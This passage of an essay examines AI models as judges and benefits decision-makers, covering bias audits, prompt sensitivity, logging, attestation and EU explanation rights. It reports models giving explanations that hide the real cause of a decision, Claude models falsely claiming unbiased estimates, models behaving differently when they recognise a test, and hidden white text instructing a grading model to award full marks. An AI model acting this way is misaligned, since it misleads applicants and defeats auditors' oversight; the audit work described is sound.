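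The other reading is that the models fail to account for sympathy, which judges rightly weigh because it often alerts them that a rule has produced a result nobody wanted. Posner and Saran lean towards this view in their blog post, which suggests that experienced judges' departures from strict formalism may be essential to judging. Their main evidence is that the models decided cases like law students. If experienced judges are better at judging than students, the models are probably worse at it than experienced judges.

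This inference is weaker than it looks, because judges may be much better than students at running a trial or recognising a dishonest witness without being any better at keeping their feelings out of an appeal on a point of law. Posner and Saran conclude in *Judge AI* that whether the model was a better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have failed to resolve for centuries.

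Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the court is deciding. A driver's remorse has no bearing on whether Kansas or Nebraska law covers an accident, but a judge may properly consider it when sentencing the driver. A standard such as "unable to live safely at home" requires the official to consider the applicant's circumstances, so an official who ignored them would not be following the law. Katz and Zamir's result is therefore the more troubling one. Insensitivity to sympathy does no harm where sympathy is irrelevant, but their models also failed to combine two considerations that both mattered.

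In their blog post, Posner and Saran suggested that a model like GPT-4o could be valuable where strict application of rules is desirable, though they doubted there were many such cases. They were writing about courts, which tend to get the disputes that clear rules have not settled. A benefits office, by contrast, routinely applies fixed limits.

### Posner's doubts

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a public lecture in April 2026 in which Posner returned to these experiments. He thinks AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon. Two of his three reasons are that a model's explanation of its decision may not be what produced it, and that courts belong to a complicated institution, with a hierarchy and political pressures, that would be hard to reproduce artificially.

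His remaining reason could explain the models' formalism. Judges write opinions as if the law had led them to the result, whatever else influenced them. Posner calls this the "official story". A model trained on those opinions learns how judges justify their decisions but not how they make them. Law students, who also learn law mainly from published opinions, might be formalist for the same reason.

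This explanation is plausible but untested. Developers also train their models to follow instructions, which could make a model formalist when it is told to apply the law. That would fit Katz and Zamir's finding that the same models abandon legal rules when told to do justice. A model that had only learned the official story would be less likely to do so.

Posner sees some advantages in AI models, which are very good at recognising patterns across recurring facts and can write opinions that are hard to distinguish from a judge's. He noted that the American Arbitration Association has developed a system intended to make decisions faster and much cheaper, so AI might come into wider use in private disputes before it does in court. But he wants a human to decide cases that are close enough to go either way, so that people can argue about the decision.

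Someone who has waited two years for a hearing might care less about who decides a close case. But Posner identifies an issue that accuracy scores don't measure. In a close case, the law doesn't settle the outcome, so the decision-maker exercises power over someone without being able to say that the law required it. People can criticise a judge for how she used that power, and in some places vote her out.

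### Closer to the average judge

Sentencing is a harder test than choice of law because nobody knows the correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Justice Quarterly, 2026) compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers tried several kinds of prompt, including some with worked examples and some that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

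The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, though they acknowledged that the correct sentence is unknown. All the models deviated less from that average than the judges did. The study suggests that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

The finding about consistency agrees with Katz and Zamir's. The finding about accuracy doesn't follow from the evidence, because averaging the judges' decisions removes their noise but keeps any bias they share. Suppose five judges impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years for the same crime, an average of 8, and a model always imposes 10. The model's average squared distance from 8 is 4 and the judges' is 8, so the model does better on a measure like the study's. If the right sentence isn't 8 years, though, the model may be less accurate than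 the judges.

| If the right sentence is | Judges' average squared error | Model's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 17 | 25 |
| 7 years | 9 | 9 |
| 8 years | 8 | 4 |
| 11 years | 17 | 1 |

If the judges are already too harsh and the model is harsher still, the model is further from the correct sentence than they are, however consistent it is. The researchers reason that a model which beats the judges on this benchmark is closer to any plausible correct sentence. In the example, that is true only if the correct sentence is more than seven years. Someone who thinks the courts punish violence too severely has no reason to accept the average sentence as even a rough guide to the correct one.

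Two cases are also too few to show whether a model distinguishes sensibly between offenders.

### Uniform answers that lean

Patel and colleagues avoided the problem of a correct answer by comparing their 26 models only with people. Of the 500 people they surveyed, about half gave the "reasonable" quantity in each of the 25 situations and the rest the "ideal" one. The models gave only the reasonable quantity. Their lean towards the government and companies appeared on these questions:

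| Question | People's median | Models' median | Chance that a model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 66% |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 79% |
| GPS tracking without a warrant (weeks) | 1 | 2 | 62% |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 94% |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 17% |
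| Likelihood that a polluting company will pollute again (%) | 50 | 30 | 29% |
| Ban on working for a competitor (months) | 6 | 12 | 78% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human answer, counting ties as half. If the two groups answered alike, it would be 50%.

The traffic stop shows how answers can be uniform and still favor one side. At least three-quarters of the models' answers were 15 minutes or more, and at least half were exactly 15. People's answers were typically about 3 minutes away from their median of 12. If each answer is treated as a limit, people would disagree about a 14-minute stop, and at least half would think it too long. Most of the models' answers would make it reasonable. The two medians are only three minutes apart, but drivers who now win some of these disputes would lose nearly all of them if models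 decided them.

Uniform answers matter for the status quo because disagreement is one of the ways it changes. When juries differ about how long a police stop should last, some drivers win, which gives the police a reason to keep stops short. A uniform answer removes those occasional defeats for the police. If it also favours the side that already has more power, the weaker side can't hope for a better result from a different judge.

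Existing law may be a source of the lean. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, which is also the models' median for detention. Almost all the models put the notice a landlord should give a tenant before entering at 24 hours, a figure found in many state and local laws. If the models were reproducing such rules, they were giving existing law as the answer to a question about what is reasonable. Patel and colleagues did not test this explanation.

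On the detention question, however, the models' answers varied more than people's. They typically lay 60 days from their median, compared with 8 days for people. The researchers list this measure of spread for 22 questions. The models' answers were more uniform than people's on 13 of them, more varied on five, and equally varied on four.

Not every difference favours the powerful. The models tended to let a city charge less for a permit to demonstrate than people would, and to tolerate fewer data breaches at a technology company. Patel and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say they did not design the questions to detect a lean towards government or business. They also told the models not to reason before answering, and all 26 models date from 2024 or 2025.

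They also found that the models' answers resembled those of men, white people, older people and graduates slightly more than those of other people. On 22 of the 25 questions, none of these groups of people differed significantly from its counterpart.

Language models can also share a lean in a different direction. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models with Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare themselves with candidates. All 66 fell in one narrow region to the left of the parliament's centre. On the main left-right axis, their distance from that centre was 3.6 times the typical spread between the models. The result was the same for Chinese and American models, and for openly published and closed ones. The subtitle calls the bias "instrument-dependent", so neither study is a sound basis for concluding that language models bring one political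 outlook to every case.

### Changing one fact about the person

Matched-pair tests address impartiality more directly. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran the largest such test of models as judges. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered one feature at a time, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each of the 65 features, they left out crimes to which it was legally relevant, such as bribery when the feature was occupation. They tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions of the facts.

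With 96 comparisons for each model, about five would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Hu and colleagues found more significant results than chance would explain in 14 of 15 models when the randomness setting was at its minimum. The defendant's wealth affected the sentence in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age affected it in only one. Features of the court and the judge, which a defendant can't control, produced slightly more bias than features of the crime and the people involved.

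The biases tended to match those other researchers have found in real courts. Women generally got shorter sentences where sex made a difference, and people registered in rural areas got longer ones where household registration did. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were also more biased. This is another reason to be careful with a benchmark that scores models on agreement with judges, since a model can agree with them more by learning their prejudices.

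None of the models came very close to the real sentences. On average, their sentences were off by 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so many of the models' sentences must have been far too long. The result makes the Justice Quarterly finding look less general, although the two studies used different models and prompts and the laws of different countries.

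Some of the statistically significant biases may be small, because with about a thousand judgments for each feature, even a small effect can be significant. Comparisons that use the same judgments are also not fully independent. Hu and colleagues tested mainly small and medium-sized models without extended reasoning. They found that newer models in their sample were no fairer than older ones, but caution that the field is developing quickly.

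Most tests of more recent models concern hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared applicants who differed only in name, using about 6,000 real American job advertisements and 14 models from GPT-3.5 to the latest generation. Each model scored 24,024 pairs in the race comparison. Only one model favoured names that suggest a white applicant, and it also favoured male names. Models that favoured names suggesting a Black applicant tended to favour female names. The discrimination that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers has therefore largely disappeared or reversed in this test, but a preference for Black women's names is also a bias.

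Other audits disagree about the direction, and the format of the test may be part of the reason. Vohra and Ravikiran, in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), gave models applications for jobs and loans, and descriptions of patients awaiting treatment, that were identical except for the name. They planned 36 comparisons before collecting any data. With that many tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 84% if the tests are independent and there is no bias at all:

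1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84

In its review of bias audits, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of the 36 differences remained significant after correction. Asking the model to rank applications against each other instead of rating them separately had effects about as large as those of race and sex. An agency could therefore pass or fail its own audit by changing how it asks the question.

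A test that finds no bias from names also leaves other cues untested. The same review cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and another study in which nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of anonymised CVs. An asylum claim contains pages of the applicant's own words, so a test that changes only the name would miss bias triggered by how the applicant writes.

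A small experiment shows that a model can be both partial and inconsistent. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) described the same employment discrimination case with either an ordinary or a prestigious company as the defendant. Five models awarded between 1.6 and 3.1 times as much against the prestigious company. In earlier research people had awarded three times as much, so most of the models were less affected. But the models' awards varied widely when Liu repeated the question. One version of GPT-5 gave anything from $8 million to $35 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from $20 million to $325 million. The low noise in Katz and Zamir's experiments evidently does not extend to every kind of decision, and an open-ended sum of money can vary much more than a choice between two outcomes.

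The effect also runs in the opposite direction to the one Patel and colleagues found, since the more prominent company did worse here. A model that leans towards corporations in general questions won't necessarily lean towards the corporation in a particular case.

A defendant's appeal for sympathy can also sway models. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with assigned political views and collected 432,000 decisions in controversial criminal cases. An emotional statement by the defendant could make the verdict harsher, because the simulated jurors sometimes took it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. The assigned ideology also strongly affected severity, so the same model could be lenient or severe depending on its role.

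### The choices behind the question

Some judges already consult language models, and Posner cited surveys in which a majority of federal judges reported using AI tools. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, heard a case about whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed in his opinion that he had asked a model, although its answer did not determine the outcome. Newsom believes that courts should generally give legal words their ordinary meaning, and he suggested that models might help identify it because they are trained on large amounts of everyday language.

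Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025) that this moves a judge's discretion somewhere less visible. Words get their meaning from context, so someone has to decide how much context to give the model, and that decision may settle the case. In a later case, the court had to consider whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" her. Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, and their definitions consistently required tangible force. He could instead have described the robbery and asked whether the cashier was physically restrained. The law doesn't specify which question to ask, and the answers might differ.

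Pruss and Allen accept that if all judges agreed on one model and one way of asking it questions, interpretation might become more consistent and depend less on individual judges' quirks. But the engineers who selected the training data and designed the model would then make the remaining choices, and the effects of those choices would be harder to notice than the effects of a judge picking a convenient dictionary.

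Checking the model against a survey would not solve this problem. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT what counts as a "vehicle" under a rule banning vehicles from a park, and tried different prompts until its answers resembled those in an earlier survey of people. Pruss and Allen reply that Engel and McAdams chose the result they considered correct and adjusted the questions to reproduce it. They add that even a perfect prediction of public opinion would not establish what a law means. Judges who look for ordinary meaning usually ask how a *reasonable* reader would understand the text, and deciding what is reasonable requires a value judgment.

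*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Harvard Law School reported on a panel whose members, including Newsom, agreed that models should not make the final decision in a legal dispute, though several thought them useful in legal practice.

Pruss and Allen's objection is strong against the claim that a model makes interpretation objective, but weaker against the claim that it makes interpretation easier to check. A judge who relies on her own sense of a word also chooses a context, usually without telling anyone. Newsom argued that models are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries if the judge documents the research. His readers know what he asked the models about the gun and the cashier, so a critic can ask them the other question and publish the answer. If a benefits agency kept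 only the model's reply, a claimant could not check it this way.

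## Whether a language model can be audited like other software

A benefits agency that saved both its questions to the model and the model's replies would still lack most of what Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends on. The expert in the loan example could change the training records, the inputs or the objective and then retrain the model.

An agency that rents a language model can't offer this. The supplier holds the training text and can replace the model with a new one. The developer trained the model to continue text and then to give answers that people rated highly, so there is no objective specific to carers that an auditor could replace with a fairer one. Because the model reads the whole file, the agency can't easily say, as the city could, that it never gave the model the applicant's sex.

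An outsider can therefore measure a gap between two groups but can't work out how much of it comes from the objective, the inputs or the training. The only new thing to inspect is the agency's instructions to the model. An expert can rewrite them, run the same files and see whether the gap narrows, which is a rough substitute for changing the objective and requires no retraining. Otherwise she has to change the files and compare the decisions, which she can do thousands of times at little cost.

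### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a foreign-sounding surname lowers the approval rate by 2 percentage points. She runs matched pairs that differ only in the surname and counts those in which the decision changes. The number of pairs she needs is roughly

pairs = 7.85 × *s* / *g*²

where *s* is the share of pairs in which the decision changes and *g* is the gap she wants to detect. The 7.85 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap.

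| Share of pairs in which the decision changes | Pairs needed to detect a 2-point gap |
|---|---|
| 2% (all in the same direction) | 400 |
| 6% | 1,200 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 3,900 |

Suppose an auditor runs 1,200 pairs of files that differ only in surname, and the model's decision changes in 72 of them. In 48 of these, the model approves only the file with the familiar surname, and in 24, only the file with the foreign one. The difference is 24 pairs, or 2 percentage points. If surnames made no difference, the 72 changes would split about evenly, and the two counts would typically differ by about √72, or 8.5, so a difference of 24 is hard to attribute to chance.

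If she had to compare different applicants, as researchers usually must with officials' real decisions, she would need about 9,800 files in each group, assuming the agency approves half of them. Matching requires fewer files because it removes most of the variation unrelated to surnames. To test 20 features without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm, she would need more pairs, about 2,200 for each feature.

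Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of audit. They had one language model suggest features that might influence another model's decisions, then tested each feature on between 766 and 2,500 applications for jobs, loans or university places. Across seven models, they found gaps of about 1.5 to 6 points that were mostly absent from the models' written reasoning. The gaps involving sex favoured women, and those involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Two models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, which few auditors would have thought to check. To test the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 trials, and the method detected the bias in 34. It can still detect only biases involving features that a person or a model has suggested.

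### One file, many runs

The auditor can use the 1,200 pairs to learn about the average applicant, but the lawyer for the man who applied for a carer wants to know about one file. A language model can give different answers to the same file, so a single pair may mislead the lawyer. He needs to run both versions of the file many times.

| | Approvals in 50 runs, original surname | Approvals in 50 runs, new surname | Likely explanation |
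|---|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 0 | 50 | The surname decides the case |
| File 2 | 26 | 24 | Random variation in a close case |
| File 3 | 20 | 35 | Both |

In File 2, a single run of each version would have given different decisions about half the time, and the lawyer might have attributed the difference to the surname. The 50 runs show a gap of 4 points, less than the 10 or so that chance alone typically produces. In File 3 the gap is 30 points, which is too large to plausibly be chance.

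The auditor can make the same correction for her 1,200 pairs by submitting every file twice without changing it. If 48 decisions change, about 24 in each direction, random variation probably accounts for 48 of her 72 changes and the surname for the other 24. Random changes tend to cancel out when she calculates the gap, but they increase the number of pairs she needs.

How much the answers vary depends on the model and the question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) prepared 500 questions from cases in which American appeals judges had split two to one. They put each question to three models 20 times, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Twenty runs are a strict test, since a model that gave its less common answer only 1% of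 the time would contradict itself on 18% of questions. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposing answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only different weighing of the arguments. The losing side could still object that the outcome was arbitrary, and the researchers cite a Virginia judge who was removed by the state's supreme court after he settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin.

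Newer models still vary. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine models judge mostly borderline material, such as posts that might be toxic. Repeating the identical question changed 1.1% of the verdicts of Claude 4.6 Opus and 11.7% of those of a reasoning version of Grok 4.1. Some systems do better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 questions twice to five models that return a choice with a probability attached. Four gave the same decision every time and the fifth did so 96% of the time. (Fifty repeats without a change are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.)

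An average can also hide a few cases that the model decides almost at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models changed about 14% of their verdicts on average, but only 4% to 6% on the typical question and more than 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. An agency could look for such cases by running each application several times and sending it to a caseworker if the answers differ.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose a mistake that it makes every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tested models on reading contracts, therefore counts consistently correct answers separately from those that are merely consistent. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid clauses from real contracts and asked models and people to predict what the clauses had provided. The models were right 88% of the time and lawyers 59%. But one follow-up question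 asked what a bottle manufacturer could charge for surplus stock. In all 84 runs where a model had answered the main question about that contract correctly, it got the follow-up wrong, and in 81 of them it chose the same wrong answer.

### The wording of the question

An agency also has to decide how to ask the model about a file. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked in nine different ways whether the policyholder was covered. One version asked for "yes or no", another for "no or yes", and a third asked whether the model agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered. The model reached the same verdict all nine times in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

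For one version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, the rate of "covered" verdicts changed by 64 percentage points when the question asked whether it agreed that the policyholder was "not covered" rather than "covered". The change was 46 points for the version trained to follow instructions.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for an agency buying a model today. The 15 models included GPT-2, from 2019, and none of them reasoned before answering. Four of the nine wordings produced about two-thirds of the minority verdicts, and three of those four involved disagreement or a negative. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes. Arbel and Hoffman used newer models and asked in separate sessions whether each party to a contract dispute should win. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. When a model was inconsistent,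 its answers must have favored both parties or neither.

Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises a 2025 experiment in which models repeated their decisions on identical scenarios far more reliably than people did, but often reacted more sharply than people to small changes. This weakens the claim that a model treats like cases alike, because two real applicants never submit identical files. A model could give the same answer to one file 50 times and a different answer to another file that a caseworker would consider equivalent.

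Because a model's answers can change with wording, someone who wants a particular result can also keep rephrasing the question until the model gives it. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". An agency can guard against it by fixing its instructions before applications arrive and having the auditor test those exact words. The auditor should also try a few equivalent wordings. If switching between them moves the approval rate by 10 points, the agency is setting policy through its choice of words. For court cases, Arbel and Hoffman propose that a party relying on a model's answer disclose the model, its version and the full instructions so the other side can run its own queries.

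### Reasons that leave something out

A language model can also write a letter explaining a refusal, and the letter may read better than a caseworker's. Arcuschin and colleagues describe two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for members of minority religions, and only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed with the applicant's religion mentioned it.

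In another common test, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that used the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), earlier research found that models trained to reason mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time, although their explanations are generally more faithful than those of other models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 openly available models whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did, so an agency can't assume that a larger model's explanations are more accurate.

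*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to detect bias in its answers. In five models, bias in the reasoning steps was only loosely related to bias in the answers. An auditor also can't rely on a model's claim to be impartial. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues gave models estimation problems whose answers could be influenced by the models' own values. Claude models falsely stated in their reasoning that their estimates were unbiased, whereas Qwen models explained how their values had biased theirs.

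People are often wrong about their own reasons too, but an outsider can check a model's stated reasons by experiment. If the letter refuses the man a carer because he can climb stairs, his lawyer can change that entry and run the file through the model another 50 times. If the model still refuses every time, the refusal didn't depend on the stairs. The lawyer still won't know what it did depend on, but he can test the next likely reason in the same way.

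### When the model recognises a test

Researchers have found that models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. A good audit result could therefore be poor evidence of how a model treats real applicants.

Artificial files probably make a test easier for the model to recognise. The software that Arcuschin and colleagues used to vary applications sometimes produced unlikely combinations, such as a man called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. An auditor can reduce the risk by changing one entry in a real past file and sending it through the same channel, with the same instructions, as a live application. She can also resubmit unchanged files and compare the model's decisions with its original ones. If it approved 50% of those files in ordinary use and approves 60% in the test, she should not trust the audit. Equal rates would be reassuring but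 would not prove that the model treats the altered files as it would real ones.

### When the supplier changes the model

An audit applies only to the version that the auditor tested. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme say they cannot guarantee that their results can be reproduced, because the companies that make the models keep developing them in private. Even a better model could have a new bias, or respond differently to instructions that an agency wrote for the old one.

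The auditor can easily repeat the test for future applicants by running her 1,200 pairs on the new version. This doesn't help past applicants if the supplier has withdrawn the version used to decide their cases. An agency can avoid losing old versions by running an openly available model on its own computers and keeping a copy. Otherwise it needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep old versions available for as long as people can appeal.

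### Logs and repeatable results

Auditing a model's decisions requires keeping the model and logging, for each decision, the version, the settings, the full instructions, the file exactly as the model read it and the complete reply. Ordinary chat programs are poorly suited to this. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman object in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that these programs present a single answer and hide the random variation behind it. They argue that suitable tools, rather than the models themselves, make the research transparent, in reply to Judge Newsom, who had counted transparency among the advantages of consulting language models. They recommend programs that archive the answers and display many of them side by side.

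Evidence is easiest to keep for coded rules, because the rules and inputs are enough to reproduce a decision. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) lists six kinds of information that a decision record should contain. Coded rules supply five of them almost automatically. He concludes that the existing scheme cannot properly capture any of the six when several AI agents divide a decision among themselves. He analyzed system designs but did not run a trial on working systems. He also warns that a log may be enough to replay a decision without showing whether the process was appropriate.

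Reproducing a language model's decision exactly is difficult, even with the randomness setting at zero. One possible cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A supplier's machines may do millions of such sums in a different order from one request to the next, and a tiny difference can change a close decision.

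At least some systems can repeat a decision exactly. One of the models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* returned identical probabilities, down to the last digit, for every repeated request. This lets an outsider confirm that the model produces the recorded decision from that file. But repeatability can also make a close case look clear. If the agency made File 2 repeatable, the model might refuse it 50 times out of 50, although an irrelevant change could still reverse the result. In *Jagged Judges*, adding a string of random characters to the instructions changed between 2.4% and 11.8% of verdicts, even though the models were told to ignore it. An auditor of a repeatable system should test it with small changes like this, because running the same file again will only produce the same result.

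### Proof of what ran

An applicant still has only the agency's word that the log is true. The cryptographic commitment that Kroll and colleagues proposed can show that an agency settled on its program in advance. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to show which model and instructions processed a particular application. The method is meant for a public body that uses a language model to help score research proposals and wants to keep its scoring criteria secret, so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model.

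The method, remote attestation, works roughly as follows:

1. The agency calculates a short code from the proposal as it arrived. Any later change to the proposal would produce a different code.
2. Software removes hidden content, such as white text on a white background telling the model to award full marks, and records anything suspicious. The agency calculates a second code from the cleaned text.
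3. The model runs in a sealed part of the processor, which even the computer's owner cannot read or alter.
4. The processor measures the software it has loaded, including the model, the instructions and the scoring criteria, and signs a report of the result.
5. The system signs a dated record that ties all these codes to the score.

An auditor can then check that the approved model, with the approved instructions, read the right proposal and that nobody altered the score afterwards, but she has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Mathematical proofs of the whole computation would be stronger, but Bicakci thinks they would require far too much computation for models of this size.

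As Bicakci says, attestation does not prove that a score is fair or scientifically correct. A biased model would still receive a valid record. The method is most useful together with an audit. If the man's refusal carries the same code as the system on which the auditor ran her 1,200 pairs, he knows that her findings are about the system that refused him.

### Looking inside the model

Amodei hoped researchers would find hidden biases by examining a model's internal workings, and they have made some progress. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier research on hiring in which a model's internal representations of applicants' demographic features drove biases similar to the ones in their own results. Such work can confirm a cause that outside tests only suggest, but it requires access to the model's internal values, which most agencies that rent a model don't have.

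Inspecting a model's internal workings is not yet a dependable way to explain its decisions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of models' behaviour by changing the input and observing what happened. Tools for examining internal workings did not improve the explanations for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, even when the model wrote out its reasoning. This result comes from one small model, so it doesn't establish what the method will achieve, and the tools may improve. But an inspection that finds no bias may have missed it, so an agency would still need to test the model with matched pairs.

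### The judge who cannot be re-run

None of these audits is possible with a human judge. The 1974 sentencing experiment compared judges with each other on the same files, but a judge can't decide a case afresh once she has decided it.

The nearest substitute is to compare similar cases, as *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did for 21 magistrates who decide bail in Harris County, Texas, using records of more than 22,000 cases. A magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

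Similar defendants still differ, so the 76% does not measure random variation. The researchers examined a sample of decisions that none of their simple models of a magistrate's behaviour could explain. Each involved an error in the records, charges from outside the county or a detail of the case missing from the data. Some of the magistrates' apparent inconsistency may therefore have been careful judgment, and nobody can find out how much. With a language model, a defendant's lawyer could measure the random variation by submitting the same file 50 times, provided the court had kept the file, the instructions and that version of the model.

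## Whether law and human review make decisions open to challenge

A defendant's lawyer can run that test only if something obliges the court to keep the model and let him use it. All four positions depend on such obligations. Someone has to keep records, outsiders need access to them, the person affected needs an explanation, and someone must have the power to correct a wrong decision. By late 2026, European law had done the most about explanation and much less about access.

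### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article applies to coded rules, trained predictors and language models alike. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it.

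The word "solely" could have made this right easy to avoid. SCHUFA, a German company, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders make the decisions.

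If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, it had no duty to explain the refusal to her, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. Gaps like this also occur without AI. Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Data Patching*, interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had trouble using one institution's records at another. Often both institutions had followed their own rules, so an audit of either one alone would have missed the problem.

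The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

The judges did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. The score plainly determines the outcome if a bank refuses 98 out of 100 people with low scores, but probably doesn't if staff read the files and refuse 60. Banks therefore have a reason to make an employee confirm each refusal and then argue that a human decided. Courts can reject that argument. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, because it found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part.

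Article 22 applies less clearly to systems like Amsterdam's Smart Check, which chose whom to investigate but left people to decide on benefits. An applicant would have to show that an investigation is itself a serious enough effect.

### The right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet when it refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". Neither could explain why the phone company had turned her down.

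An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better answer. The company sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the company should disclose: the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

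The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a company cannot satisfy the law by handing over a formula or a description of every step. It also cannot refuse because its system is too complicated to explain. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

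This amounts to a matched-pair test that the company runs for the customer. In the earlier loan example, the city could tell the woman who scored 68 that she would have scored 74 without her ten months out of work. She could then argue that a break to care for a baby doesn't predict whether she will repay. But the city chooses which change to report. It might instead tell her, truthfully, that she would have passed with a longer job record, and she would never learn how much the break had lowered her score.

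She also sees only her own file, so the explanation can't show the gap between men and women. The expert's list of other people's scores was meant for checking CK's own score, but it would also have brought her closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues want. The CJEU did not give her a right to it. If an explanation would include other people's data, the company must give that data to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

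People can partly overcome this limit by pooling the information they receive. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their employment rights, as Turki (2026) notes in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*.

An agency that uses a language model may find the ruling hard to comply with, because it doesn't know what principles the model applied. A well-written refusal letter would not be enough if its reasons had nothing to do with the result. The agency could rerun the model, changing one entry in the file at a time, and report, for example, that the model approved the man's carer in 41 of 50 runs once the file no longer said he could climb stairs. That fits the judges' suggestion, but they were considering a credit score and have not ruled on a case like this.

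CK waited more than five years after her first victory for this answer, which the Vienna court still had to apply, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

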